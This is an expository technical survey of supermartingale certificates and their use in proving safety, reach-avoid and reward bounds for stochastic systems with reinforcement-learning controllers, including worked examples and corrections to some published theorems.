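# Martingale certificates for stochastic systems and the certified robustness of reinforcement learning controllers

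## Learned controllers, random disturbances and what a certificate proves

A supermartingale certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a randomly disturbed system, and this number does not rise, on average, from one step to the next. Together with a few side conditions, this proves a property of the system's whole future, for example that the system enters a dangerous state with probability at most 1%. The method grew out of control theory and the analysis of randomised computer programs. Since about 2021, researchers have extended it to neural network certificates, and later to neural network controllers.

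Many of those controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the current state of the system into an action. A policy can do very well on average and still carry no guarantee. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, observe that most safety-aware reinforcement learning algorithms optimise expected reward and pursue safety only empirically. Some methods do come with a theorem about the best possible policy, but training may produce a different one. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that the theorem gives no assurance about a policy that is not the best, except possibly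 when there are finitely many states and actions.

### The system and its controller

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the system has a state x, a list of numbers such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The policy π turns the state into an action u = π(x). A disturbance ω, a fresh random draw from a fixed distribution, completes the picture, and the next state is

x′ = f(x, u, ω).

The function f, called the dynamics, represents the physics. Chatterjee and colleagues assume that the set of states is closed and bounded and that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. Both assumptions are common in control theory, and computer checks of certificates rely on them.

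The policy π is fixed after training, and substituting it into the dynamics gives x′ = f(x, π(x), ω). The next state then depends only on the current state and a fresh random disturbance ω. A random process with this property is called a Markov process. Reinforcement learning texts usually start with a Markov decision process, which specifies the probabilities of the next state for each state and action but not how the action is chosen. Fixing the policy gives the same Markov process.

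In a simple example, a controller's error x is a whole number from 0 to 10. At every step the controller applies u = −1, and the disturbance ω is 0 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The next error is x′ = x + u + ω, so the error falls by 1 with probability 0.6 and rises by 1 with probability 0.4. It starts at 3, and the run stops when it reaches either 0, the target, or 10, which is unsafe. This system doesn't need a certificate because a few lines of algebra solve it exactly, but we can use the exact solution to check how much a certificate captures.

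### Safety, reaching a target, and reward

Safety means that the state never enters a given unsafe set. Reachability means that the state eventually enters a given target set. A reach-avoid property combines the two, requiring the state to enter the target set without first entering the unsafe set. Because the disturbance is random, the claim for each property is that it holds with probability at least a threshold ρ from every permitted initial state.

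Safety alone can be of little use, since a robot that never leaves its charging station is safe but does no work. In the example, though, safety and reach-avoid have the same probability. From any error between 1 and 9, nine falls in a row are enough to end the run at 0 and have probability 0.6⁹, about 1%. Every block of nine steps has at least this chance of ending a run still in progress, so the run eventually stops with probability 1, and if it never reaches 10, it must stop at 0.

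The remaining property is the level of reward, which different papers define differently. Abate and colleagues use the discounted return, the infinite sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Its expected value, as a function of the starting state, is the policy's value function. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) add up rewards without discounting until the system reaches a terminal state, which makes sense only if the expected number of steps is finite. They then compute upper and lower bounds on the expected total, and a tail bound, which limits the probability that a single run lands far outside them. If the controller in the example receives a reward of −1 for each step, its total reward is minus the number of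 steps in the run. The best possible total is −3, from three falls in a row, and it occurs with probability 0.6³ = 0.216.

### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers call a controller robust in at least three situations, which differ in where the disturbance enters and in what anyone knows about it.

The disturbance ω above is process noise, which acts on the system's motion. For example, a gust moves the drone or a wheel slips, while the policy still receives the exact state.

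A state perturbation affects only the policy's observation of the state. Zhi and colleagues model a sensor whose error δ is random with a known distribution. The policy receives s + δ instead of the true state s, so the next state is f(s, π(s + δ)), and the true state evolves under an action chosen for a slightly different state. Their dynamics and policies are deterministic, so sensor error is the only source of randomness. This resembles process noise mathematically because the next state is still a random function of the current one. One can compute averages from its distribution, so the same style of proof applies.

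Worst-case, or adversarial, perturbations are chosen by an adversary rather than drawn from a probability distribution. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues define an adversary that may replace the observed state s with any member of an allowed set B(s), such as all readings within the sensor's margin of error. Their example is a car that plans its route by GPS and drives into a wall because its coordinates are slightly off. They also construct a three-state problem in which the policy that is optimal under true readings earns no reward once the adversary swaps the observed states, while a policy that picks actions at random still earns some.

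The allowed set can restrict each step separately or the run as a whole. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, do the latter. Their adversary picks perturbations δ₁, …, δ_T over T steps, subject to a total budget ε:

(‖δ₁‖ₚᵖ + … + ‖δ_T‖ₚᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of a perturbation. The adversary may spread the budget thinly or spend all of it at one decisive moment. To certify a policy, in this literature, is to compute a reward level below which no perturbation within the budget can push it. Li and colleagues do this for a risk-averse measure of reward, which marks a policy down for variable results.

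A worst-case guarantee is the stronger kind where one exists. If it holds for every member of B(s), it also covers random sensor noise that stays inside B(s), but not unbounded noise such as a Gaussian. Often no useful worst-case guarantee exists. In the running example, an opponent who could choose ω would choose 2 every time and drive the error from 3 to 10 in seven steps. With random disturbances, the probability of those seven steps is 0.4⁷, less than 0.2%.

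A valid worst-case bound may still be too weak to be useful. Zhang and colleagues prove that the strongest adversary can reduce a policy's value by at most a constant times the largest shift that a perturbation can cause in the policy's action probabilities. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest single reward, or about 19,800 times that reward at γ = 0.99, a common setting. No policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward at that γ, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities shift by about 1% or less.

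An adversary can attack the dynamics instead of the observations. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these as separate families and links attacks on the dynamics to robust Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities may be the worst in some set. Zhang and colleagues think that model better suits changes in physical parameters, such as an object's mass or length. Such changes also differ from process noise, because a mass that is 10% too high stays too high, whereas ω is drawn afresh at each step.

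### Estimates and proofs

The usual way to judge a learned policy is to simulate it many times and count the failures. The resulting estimate is least reliable when failures are rare. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 simulated runs without a failure. After 1,000 runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This bound can still be wrong if the sample was unlucky, and it applies only to the initial states from which the runs began.

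A certificate bounds the probability itself, from every initial state at once, without sampling runs. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, contrast such guaranteed bounds with the high-confidence bounds of statistical checking. One of their examples is a program that adds up 500 random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. They prove that the sum lies between 200 and 300 with probability at least 0.84. The actual chance of landing outside that range is below one in a billion. The bound is very loose because the proof uses only two facts, that each draw averages ½ and that it stays between 0 and 1. The same bound therefore holds for other distributions, so long as those two facts remain true.

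Recent work on learned controllers shows the same kind of gap. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains policies together with certificates for four continuous-time systems, including a noisy version of the chaotic Lorenz equations. The certificates guarantee reach-avoid with probability at least 0.95 on each system. Every simulated run succeeded, which suggests that the true probability is higher, but simulation cannot rule out rare failures.

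It excludes that only for the model, however, because the proof takes f and the distribution of ω as given. If the real machine behaves differently, the conclusion may fail. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and moves in steps of 0.01, forwards with probability ¾ and backwards with probability ¼. Its distance shrinks by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that it arrives with probability 1. Suppose the real ground has a slope between distances 7 and 3, steepest at 5. In the most extreme version the paper allows, the robot slips backwards every time it stands at 5, so it never arrives, although the proof is still correct for the model. Simulation on the same faulty model would be just as misleading.

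### Martingales, and what makes a function a certificate

The conditional expectation E[Xₜ₊₁ | X₀, …, Xₜ] is the probability-weighted average of a random process's next value, given its values so far. For a Markov process, it depends only on the current state. In the running example, if the current error is 3, the expected next error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8.

A process is a martingale if its expected next value equals its current value, a supermartingale if it is at most the current value, and a submartingale if it is at least the current value:

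- martingale: E[Xₜ₊₁ | X₀, …, Xₜ] = Xₜ
- supermartingale: E[Xₜ₊₁ | X₀, …, Xₜ] ≤ Xₜ
- submartingale: E[Xₜ₊₁ | X₀, …, Xₜ] ≥ Xₜ

The names are counterintuitive because a supermartingale tends downwards. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, likens a supermartingale to a gambler's successive fortunes in an unfair game. A martingale corresponds to a fair game. A single step of a supermartingale, martingale or submartingale may go up or down, since the definitions restrict only the average change.

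One system can yield all three kinds of process, depending on the function V applied to its state, so much of the work of certification is searching for a suitable V. In the running example, if V(x) = x, the expected next value is x − 0.2 at every error from 1 to 9, so V gives a supermartingale. If V(x) = 1.5ˣ, each step multiplies V on average by 0.6/1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1, which gives a martingale. If V(x) = 2ˣ, the average factor is 0.6/2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, which gives a submartingale. At 0 and 10 the run has stopped, so all three functions stay constant.

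Giacobbe and colleagues give a general definition that covers the certificates in common use. A supermartingale certificate is a function V of the state that satisfies a finite number of conditions, each of one of two types. A condition of the one type confines the value of V to some interval while the state is in a given region. The other type, the expected-decrease condition, bounds the expected change in one step:

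E[V(x′) | x] − V(x) ≤ l(x) for every state x in a given region,

where l(x) is 0 if V must merely not rise, and a negative number if it must fall. Both types concern single states and single steps, yet what follows from them concerns entire runs. Take V(x) = x again. It starts at 3, it cannot go below 0, and it loses 0.2 per step on average until the run stops. A run therefore cannot last longer than 3/0.2 = 15 steps on average. Nine small calculations, one for each error from 1 to 9, have settled a question about infinitely many possible runs. Other conditions yield other conclusions. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative supermartingale ever climbs to a high value, and reward martingales, which add each step's reward to the expected next value, bound a policy's total reward.

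The state can consist of more than one number. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan consider a race in which a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare and advances by 1 each turn. A coin toss decides whether the hare stays put or jumps a random distance between 0 and 10. The tortoise's lead shrinks by 1.5 per turn on average and can never fall below −9, since the race ends as soon as the hare is in front. By the same argument as before, the race lasts at most (30 + 9)/1.5 = 26 turns on average. In the worst case it never ends, because the hare never moves.

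A person can check the conditions by hand if the system has only a few states. A pendulum or a drone has infinitely many, and the expected next value of a neural network generally has no convenient formula, so checking the conditions for a learned controller is itself a computational problem.

### Origins

Martingale certificates are modelled on the Lyapunov function, a non-negative function of the state that falls along every path of a deterministic system and so shows that the system settles down. In the 1960s Harold Kushner extended the idea to noisy systems by requiring the function to fall only in expectation, and he set out the theory in his 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, used such functions to bound the probability that a system reaches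 an unsafe set, and showed that convex optimisation can construct them when the dynamics are polynomial. In 2013 Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan brought martingales to the automatic analysis of programs, using linear functions whose coefficients a constraint solver could find. Researchers began using neural networks as certificates in 2021, first for randomised programs. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2022) extended the approach to control systems and aimed to cover those with neural network policies. Zhi and colleagues used certificates to bound reward, where earlier work had dealt with reaching or avoiding sets. Most recently, Abate and colleagues proved that the value function that reinforcement learning already estimates can encode a certificate, given a suitable reward and a policy that satisfies its specification with probability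 1. So far they have tested this only on a small grid world with finitely many states.

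## Theorems that bound the probability of failure

Jean Ville's inequality, published in 1939, turns one-step conditions on a certificate into a bound on the probability that the system ever fails. Most bounds on the probability of failure apply this inequality or the idea behind its proof.

### Ville's inequality

Let X₀, X₁, X₂, … be a non-negative supermartingale, and let λ be a positive number. Then

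P(Xₜ ≥ λ for some t) ≤ E[X₀]/λ.

A gambler who starts with 1 coin in a fair game and cannot borrow therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 10 coins.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) prove the inequality in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* by stopping the process. Let τ be the first time at which X reaches λ or more, and let the stopped process equal X until τ and keep its value from then on. The stopped process is still a supermartingale, because at each step it either moves as X does or does not move. Its expected value at any time n is therefore at most E[X₀]. Its value at time n is at least λ if τ ≤ n and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is also at least λ·P(τ ≤ n). Hence P(τ ≤ n) ≤ E[X₀]/λ for every n. As n grows, P(τ ≤ n) rises to the probability that X ever reaches λ or more, so that probability is also at most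 E[X₀]/λ.

Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity is large, gives the same bound for a single time n fixed in advance. Summing that bound over 1,000 possible times would make it 1,000 times larger. Stopping each run when it first reaches the threshold avoids this increase, because each run is then counted at most once.

Ville's inequality requires that the process never go below zero. A gambler with unlimited credit who starts with 1 coin, bets it in a fair game, and doubles the stake after every loss will reach 2 coins with probability 1, but may go into debt first. Applied to this gambler's wealth, the inequality would wrongly bound that probability by ½.

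### The barrier bound

A barrier function B meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state
- E[B(x′) | x] ≤ B(x) at every state that is not unsafe

The probability that a run from state s ever fails is then at most B(s). If we freeze each run as soon as it enters the unsafe set, the values of B along the run form a non-negative supermartingale that starts at B(s) and reaches 1 or higher if the run fails. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 then gives the bound. This is the discrete-time form of the bound that Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas derived in 2007. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* that program analysts call B a non-negative repulsing supermartingale or a stochastic invariant indicator.

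In the running example, the function B(x) = x/10 is 0 at the target and 1 at the unsafe state, and between them it falls by 0.02 per step on average. The error starts at 3 and B(3) = 0.3, so the controller fails with probability at most 0.3.

The true probability is about 0.042. The bound is loose because B(x) = x/10 does not account for the downward drift. It would still satisfy every condition if the error rose and fell with equal probability, and the controller would then fail with probability exactly 0.3. Functions that curve to match the dynamics give much tighter bounds.

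There is a second proof, which uses no martingale theory. Abate and colleagues compute failure probabilities by a recursion. Let pₜ(s) be the probability that a run from s fails within t steps. Then p₀ is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and at a state that is not unsafe

pₜ₊₁(s) = E[pₜ(x′) | s].

B is at least p₀ everywhere. If B is at least pₜ everywhere, then at any state s that is not unsafe, B(s) ≥ E[B(x′) | s] ≥ E[pₜ(x′) | s] = pₜ₊₁(s). By induction, B is at least pₜ for every t. Since pₜ rises to the probability of ever failing as t grows, a barrier function is an upper bound on that probability at every state. The recursion also explains why lower bounds are harder to obtain, as shown below.

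In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) first look for a function that is at most 0 on initial states, is positive on unsafe states, and stays at or below 0 once it is there, whatever value the sensor noise takes. Such a function proves that no run fails. If they cannot find one, they use barrier functions, which only bound the probability of failure.

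### Failure within a fixed number of steps

For many systems, no choice of B gives a useful bound over unlimited time. If the chance of failure at each step never falls below some positive constant, the system eventually fails with probability 1, so every barrier function has B(s) ≥ 1. For these systems, we instead bound the probability of failure within T steps.

For this purpose the certificate may rise a little. Suppose that B is non-negative, at least 1 on unsafe states, and satisfies

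E[B(x′) | x] ≤ B(x) + c

for some constant c ≥ 0. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses this condition, under the name c-martingale, for discrete-time systems. The probability of failure by time T is then at most B(s) + cT.

The proof again freezes runs at the moment of failure. The average of B over all runs starts at B(s) and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most B(s) + cT. B is at least 1 on every failed run and at least 0 on the others, so the fraction of failed runs is at most this average. To get the best bound, the 2018 paper minimises c together with the largest value of B on the initial states.

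Consider a system that fails with probability 0.001 at every step. It has one safe state, where B = 0, and one unsafe state, where B = 1. The expected rise in B from the safe state is 0.001, so c = 0.001 and the probability of failure by time T is at most 0.001T. At T = 100 this certifies safety with probability 0.900, close to the true probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905. At T = 1,000 the bound reaches 1 and certifies nothing, although the system is still safe with probability 0.368. No other choice of B and c helps at T = 1,000. The bound adds c at every step, even for runs that have already failed and cannot fail again.

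Zhi and colleagues also give a variant that keeps the unlimited horizon. B may rise by up to c in a single step, at any state, as long as its expected value after k steps is no higher than at the start. Taking every k-th state splits a run into k interleaved sequences, and B is a non-negative supermartingale along each one. Applying Ville's inequality to each sequence and adding the results bounds the failure probability by kB(s) + k(k − 1)c/2, which is 2B(s) + 0.01 when k = 2 and c = 0.01. The conditions are easier to satisfy, but the bound is at least k times B(s).

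### Kushner's bound and its two cases

A more general condition lets the certificate shrink by a factor and then receive a push:

E[B(x′) | x] ≤ B(x)/α + β at every safe state, with α ≥ 1 and β ≥ 0.

The barrier condition is the case α = 1, β = 0, and the c-martingale condition is the case α = 1, β = c. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) likewise treats both as special cases of a single finite-time rule. An earlier version, *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019), traces the bound to Kushner and reports that it was tighter in practice than bounds from a method based on exponential barrier functions.

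Xue (2024), in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, restates Kushner's theorem with its exact conditions. For a starting state with B(s) < 1, the bound depends on how the push compares with the shrinkage:

| Condition | Probability of failure within T steps is at most |
|---|---|
| α = 1 | B(s) + βT |
| α > 1 and αβ > α − 1 | B(s)α^(−T) + (1 − α^(−T))·αβ/(α − 1) |
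| α > 1 and αβ ≤ α − 1 | 1 − (1 − B(s))(1 − β)^T |

The two cases for α > 1 come from the frozen runs. Suppose for simplicity that B never exceeds 1 and equals 1 on unsafe states, and let mₜ be the average of B over all runs at time t. Runs that are still safe satisfy the one-step condition. A frozen run stays at B = 1, which satisfies the condition only if 1 ≤ 1/α + β, or equivalently αβ ≥ α − 1. In that case, mₜ₊₁ ≤ mₜ/α + β, and applying this T times gives the formula in the second row.

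If αβ is smaller than α − 1, frozen runs violate that recursion. In that case 1/α is less than 1 − β, so safe runs satisfy the weaker condition E[B(x′) | x] ≤ (1 − β)B(x) + β. Frozen runs satisfy it too, because (1 − β) + β = 1. Therefore 1 − mₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − β)(1 − mₜ), and applying this T times gives the formula in the third row.

The bound in the third row fixes the problem in the example above. If B takes the values 0 and 1 as before, with β = 0.001 and α = 2, the bound on the probability of failure is 1 − 0.999^T, which is exact for every T.

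Using the wrong row can produce a false guarantee. Take a two-state system that fails with probability 0.1 per step, again with B = 0 on the safe state and 1 on the unsafe one. The one-step condition holds with α = 10 and β = 0.1. Over T = 2 steps, the second row's formula would give a safety probability of

1 − αβ/(α − 1)·(1 − α^(−T)) = 1 − (1/9)(0.99) = 0.89.

The true probability is 0.9² = 0.81. The formula's error grows with time, because its value never falls below 0.888 while the true probability tends to 0. Since αβ = 1 is less than α − 1 = 9, the third row applies and gives exactly 0.81.

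If a repair crew restores the unsafe system with probability 0.8 at each step, the system is unsafe at time 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11, and so safe at that time with probability 0.89. The second row's formula matches the probability of being unsafe at time T in this repairable system, whereas safety requires that the system has not failed at any time up to T.

In their work on learned controllers, Zhi and colleagues state the second row's formula for every α > 0, without a case condition. Their proof applies the one-step condition to runs that have already failed, although the theorem assumes that condition only outside the unsafe set. The two-state example can arise in their setting, for instance when a sensor misreads the safe state one time in ten and so triggers a fatal action. Their exponential bound on safety is valid when αβ ≥ α − 1, so anyone who uses it needs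 to check that inequality.

Xue extends the theorem to α below 1, so the certificate may grow by a factor at each step. In the running example, the first section's function 2ˣ grows by a factor of 1.1 per step on average. Dividing it by 2¹⁰ makes it 1 at the unsafe state and 1/128 at the starting error of 3. The probability of failure within T steps is then at most 1.1^T/128. At T = 10, this bound is about 0.02, while the true probability is 0.004. The bound keeps growing with T, and after 38 steps it exceeds the simple barrier function's bound of 0.3.

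### Ranking supermartingales

A bound on failure does not show that the system ever gets anywhere. For that, the certificate must fall by a fixed amount. A ranking supermartingale for a target set is a function V with V(x) ≥ 0 at every state and, for some ε > 0,

E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target.

Its existence proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced the idea to show that randomised programs terminate.

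To prove the claim, let τ be the time at which the run reaches the target, and freeze the run there. Between time n and time n + 1 the average of V over all runs falls by at least ε·P(τ > n), because only the runs still under way contribute. The average starts at V(s) and cannot go below 0, so the total fall is at most V(s):

ε·[P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + P(τ > 2) + …] ≤ V(s).

The sum in brackets equals the expected value of τ, the time to reach the target. This expected value is therefore at most V(s)/ε, which is finite, so τ is finite with probability 1.

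A ranking supermartingale must be nonnegative and must decrease in expectation by at least a fixed positive amount at each step before the target is reached. The guarantee of reaching the target needs both conditions. Suppose the state x is a positive whole number that increases by 1 at every step, so the system never reaches its target, 0. The function −x decreases by 1 at each step but is negative, while 1/x is positive but decreases by amounts that shrink toward 0, so neither is a ranking supermartingale.

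A ranking supermartingale places no condition on which states the system passes through before it reaches the target. In the running example, V(x) = x proves that a run ends at either 0 or 10 with probability 1, but not at which of the two. Combining it with the barrier function x/10 proves that the error reaches 0 with probability at least 0.7. A reach-avoid supermartingale uses one function both to prove that runs end and to bound the probability of failure.

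### Reaching the target without failing

Žikelić and colleagues define a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) for a threshold probability ρ below 1 as a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state
- for some ε > 0, E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − ρ)

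Their theorem is that, from every initial state, the system then has probability at least ρ of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set. The proof combines the two arguments already given. Let λ = 1/(1 − ρ), and assume ρ > 0, since the bound is trivial otherwise.

1. Follow V along a run until the run either enters the target or reaches a state where V is at least λ. If it enters the target while V is still below λ, set the process to 0 from then on. If V reaches λ or more, set the process to λ from then on. Call the result Xₜ.

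2. Xₜ is a non-negative supermartingale. Before the run stops, V falls by at least ε per step on average, and replacing its final value by 0 or λ can only lower Xₜ. After the run has stopped, Xₜ is constant.

3. The run stops with probability 1. Until then Xₜ falls by at least ε per step on average, so by the ranking argument the expected stopping time is at most V(s)/ε.

4. Xₜ reaches λ with probability at most 1 − ρ. This is Ville's inequality, since X₀ ≤ 1 and 1/λ = 1 − ρ.

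5. With probability at least ρ, therefore, the run stops in the target, and V stays below λ up to that moment. Every unsafe state has V ≥ λ, so the run has not visited one.

In a deterministic system, a Lyapunov function V would rule out failure, because a run that starts where V is at most 1 could never reach a state where V is higher. Noise makes occasional increases in V unavoidable. The RASM conditions allow for them, and the ratio between V on unsafe states and V on initial states determines the probability that can be certified. To certify 99%, V on the unsafe states must be at least 100 times its upper limit on the initial states.

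The fourth condition does not apply to states where V exceeds λ. The proof counts a run that reaches such a state as a failure even if it later reaches the target safely, so what it does after that cannot affect the bound. The proof also never uses the condition at states where V equals λ. If we drop the condition there too, V(x) = x/3 is a RASM for the running example. It is 1 at the starting error and 10/3 at the unsafe state, and it falls by 1/15 per step on average in between. Setting 1/(1 − ρ) = 10/3 gives ρ = 0.7.

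Both earlier certificates are special cases. For safety alone, there is no target and ε must be 0, because a run could stop only when V reaches λ, and step 4 limits how often that happens. Dividing V by λ then gives a barrier function. If there is no unsafe set, one can require the decrease at every state outside the target, which makes V a ranking supermartingale that proves arrival with probability 1. The definition does not cover ρ = 1 with an unsafe set, since 1/(1 − ρ) would be infinite.

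### Bounding failure from below

If a certificate proves that a controller fails with probability at most 0.3, the true probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. A lower bound narrows this range. If the lower bound exceeds the failure rate that the designer can accept, it also proves that the controller is not good enough, and the designer can stop searching for a better safety certificate.

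Reversing the barrier conditions does not give a valid lower bound B(s) on the probability of failure. The reversed conditions require only that B is at most 1 and does not decrease on average outside the unsafe set. The constant function B = 1 meets them for every system, including one that never fails.

The recursion from the second proof of the barrier bound shows why the reversed conditions do not give a lower bound on the probability of ever failing. As a function of the state, that probability equals 1 on unsafe states and its own expected next value everywhere else. Among all solutions of this recursion with values between 0 and 1, the failure probability is the smallest and the constant 1 is the largest. The reversed conditions guarantee only that B does not exceed the largest solution.

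*Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (2018) closes the gap with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose that η is at most 1 everywhere and

η(x) ≤ γ·E[η(x′) | x] at every state that is not unsafe.

Then the probability of failure from s is at least η(s). The constant 1 no longer qualifies, because 1 is greater than γ. In the paper's terms, discounting makes the smallest and largest solutions coincide, and the discounted solution lies below the true probability.

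Zhi and colleagues prove the rule by stopping instead. Let τ be the time of failure. Up to τ, the process γᵗη(xₜ) does not fall on average, so η(s) is at most its expected value at time n or at τ, whichever comes first. Runs that have failed by time n contribute at most 1 each, and the others at most γⁿ. Hence

η(s) ≤ P(τ ≤ n) + γⁿ,

and the last term vanishes as n grows. This shows why the rule needs both assumptions. The discount removes the runs that never fail, and the upper limit on η prevents the function from growing as fast as γⁿ shrinks.

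Zhi and colleagues state the theorem with two further conditions, which require η to be higher on every initial state than on any unsafe state. No function can satisfy both these and the other conditions. Outside the unsafe set, η is at most γ times its highest value overall, so if η is positive anywhere, it takes its largest values on unsafe states. Their proof does not use the two extra conditions, and the theorem is correct without them.

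Discounting loosens the bound, because a failure at step t counts only as γᵗ of a failure. *Categorical Liveness Checking by Corecursive Algebras* (2017), which introduced the discounted rule, gives an example in which the bound is γ/(3 − γ) and the true probability is ½. One system with these values reaches the set, gets stuck elsewhere or stays where it is, each with probability ⅓ per step. The bound is 0.43 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.99. In the running example, the best possible η gives 0.033 at γ = 0.99 and 0.041 at γ = 0.999, while the true probability is 0.042. A γ close to 1 brings the bound close to the true probability, but it leaves less room for error when a computer checks the condition.

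The discount is unnecessary if a ranking supermartingale proves that, with probability 1, every run ends either in the unsafe set or in a set where B is at most 0. The leftover term in the proof is then the fraction of runs that have not ended by time n, which also goes to 0 as n grows. For the running example, B(x) = (2ˣ − 1)/1,023 is 0 at the target and 1 at the unsafe state, and it rises on average in between. The controller therefore fails with probability at least 7/1,023, or about 0.007. The barrier function x/10 gives an upper bound of 0.3, so the failure probability is between about 0.007 and 0.3.

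B needs an upper limit even when termination is proven. For example, a gambler starts with 1 coin and stakes everything on a fair coin toss each turn until nothing is left. The fortune is a martingale, and the gambler goes broke with probability 1. If B equals the fortune and there are no unsafe states, the system cannot fail, but the rule without an upper limit would give a failure probability of at least 1. This happens because the few runs still under way hold fortunes large enough to keep the average at 1.

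Lower bounds over a fixed number of steps face the same difficulty. Xue notes that simply reversing the inequalities in the finite-time theorem gives a lower bound that is never above zero. A workable version takes a function v that is at most M everywhere and at most 1 on unsafe states, and requires

E[v(x′) | x] ≥ αv(x) + β at every safe state, with α ≥ 1 and β > 1 − α.

If α = 1, the function M − v is a ranking supermartingale whose target is the unsafe set. The expected time to failure is then at most (M − v(s))/β, and Markov's inequality shows that the system fails within T steps with probability at least

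1 − (M − v(s))/(β(T + 1)).

This version can apply only to systems that fail eventually with probability 1. For α > 1 the lower bound is

[(α^(T+1)·v(s) − M)(α − 1) + β(α^(T+1) − 1)] / [(α + β − 1)(α^(T+1) − 1)].

For the system that fails with probability 0.001 per step, let v be 0 on the safe state and 1 on the unsafe one, with β = 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the version with α = 1 gives a lower bound of only 0.001 on the probability of failure, while α = 1.002 gives 0.23. The true probability is 0.63, which equals the upper bound given by the third row of Kushner's bound.

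Zhi and colleagues offer a simpler linear rule, but it repeats the mistake about frozen runs. B must lie between 0 and β on safe states, must not exceed 1 + β on unsafe ones, and must rise by at least c per step on average while the system is safe. The theorem then states that the probability of staying safe for T steps is at most 1 − B(s) + β − cT/2. In the two-state system that fails with probability 0.1 per step, suppose B is 0.5 on the safe state and 1.5 on the unsafe one, so that β = 0.5 and c = 0.1. At T = 18 the formula gives an upper bound of 0.10, but the true probability is 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15. The proof wrongly assumes that B keeps rising after the run has failed.

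Xue's own rule is sound, but the upper limit M restricts it. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) points out that no polynomial other than a constant stays bounded on an unbounded set of states, and that a constant v gives only a trivial bound. This rules out polynomial certificates, which convex optimisation can find efficiently, for any system whose state can grow without limit. The paper's new conditions, modelled on dynamic programming, remove the restriction for finite-time safety. The recursion for pₜ suggests why a fixed horizon makes this possible. If a family of functions starts below p₀ and stays below the expected next value at each step, it remains below pₜ by induction. Every run ends at the horizon, so the proof needs no discount or upper limit to control runs that continue forever.

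## Theorems on expected reward and on tails

A controller can avoid every failure and still take too long or use too much energy. Other certificates bound the average of quantities such as time and energy over all runs, and separate inequalities bound the probability that a single run differs greatly from that average. The proofs of most bounds on averages use the optional stopping theorem.

### The optional stopping theorem

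In a fair game, a gambler's expected fortune after any fixed number of rounds equals the starting fortune. The optional stopping theorem extends this to a time that depends on the run, such as the moment when a system reaches its target. Such a time τ is called a stopping time if the history up to each step settles whether to stop there. For a martingale X and a stopping time τ that is finite with probability 1, the theorem states that E[X_τ] = E[X₀] if at least one of these conditions holds:

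- τ never exceeds some fixed number
- τ has a finite expected value, and up to τ the expected size of the next change never exceeds some fixed number, whatever has happened so far
- X stays between two fixed numbers up to time τ

For a supermartingale the conclusion becomes E[X_τ] ≤ E[X₀], and for a submartingale E[X_τ] ≥ E[X₀].

The previous section's gambler with unlimited credit, who doubles the stake after every loss, shows why the theorem needs conditions. The fortune is a martingale that starts at 1 and ends at 2 with probability 1, so the theorem's conclusion is false here. The game lasts two rounds on average, but the stakes 1, 2, 4, … have no upper limit. After n rounds, the gambler is still playing with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and in that case has a fortune of 2 − 2ⁿ. This unlikely but large debt keeps the expected fortune at 1 for every n, but the gambler has always recovered it by time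 τ.

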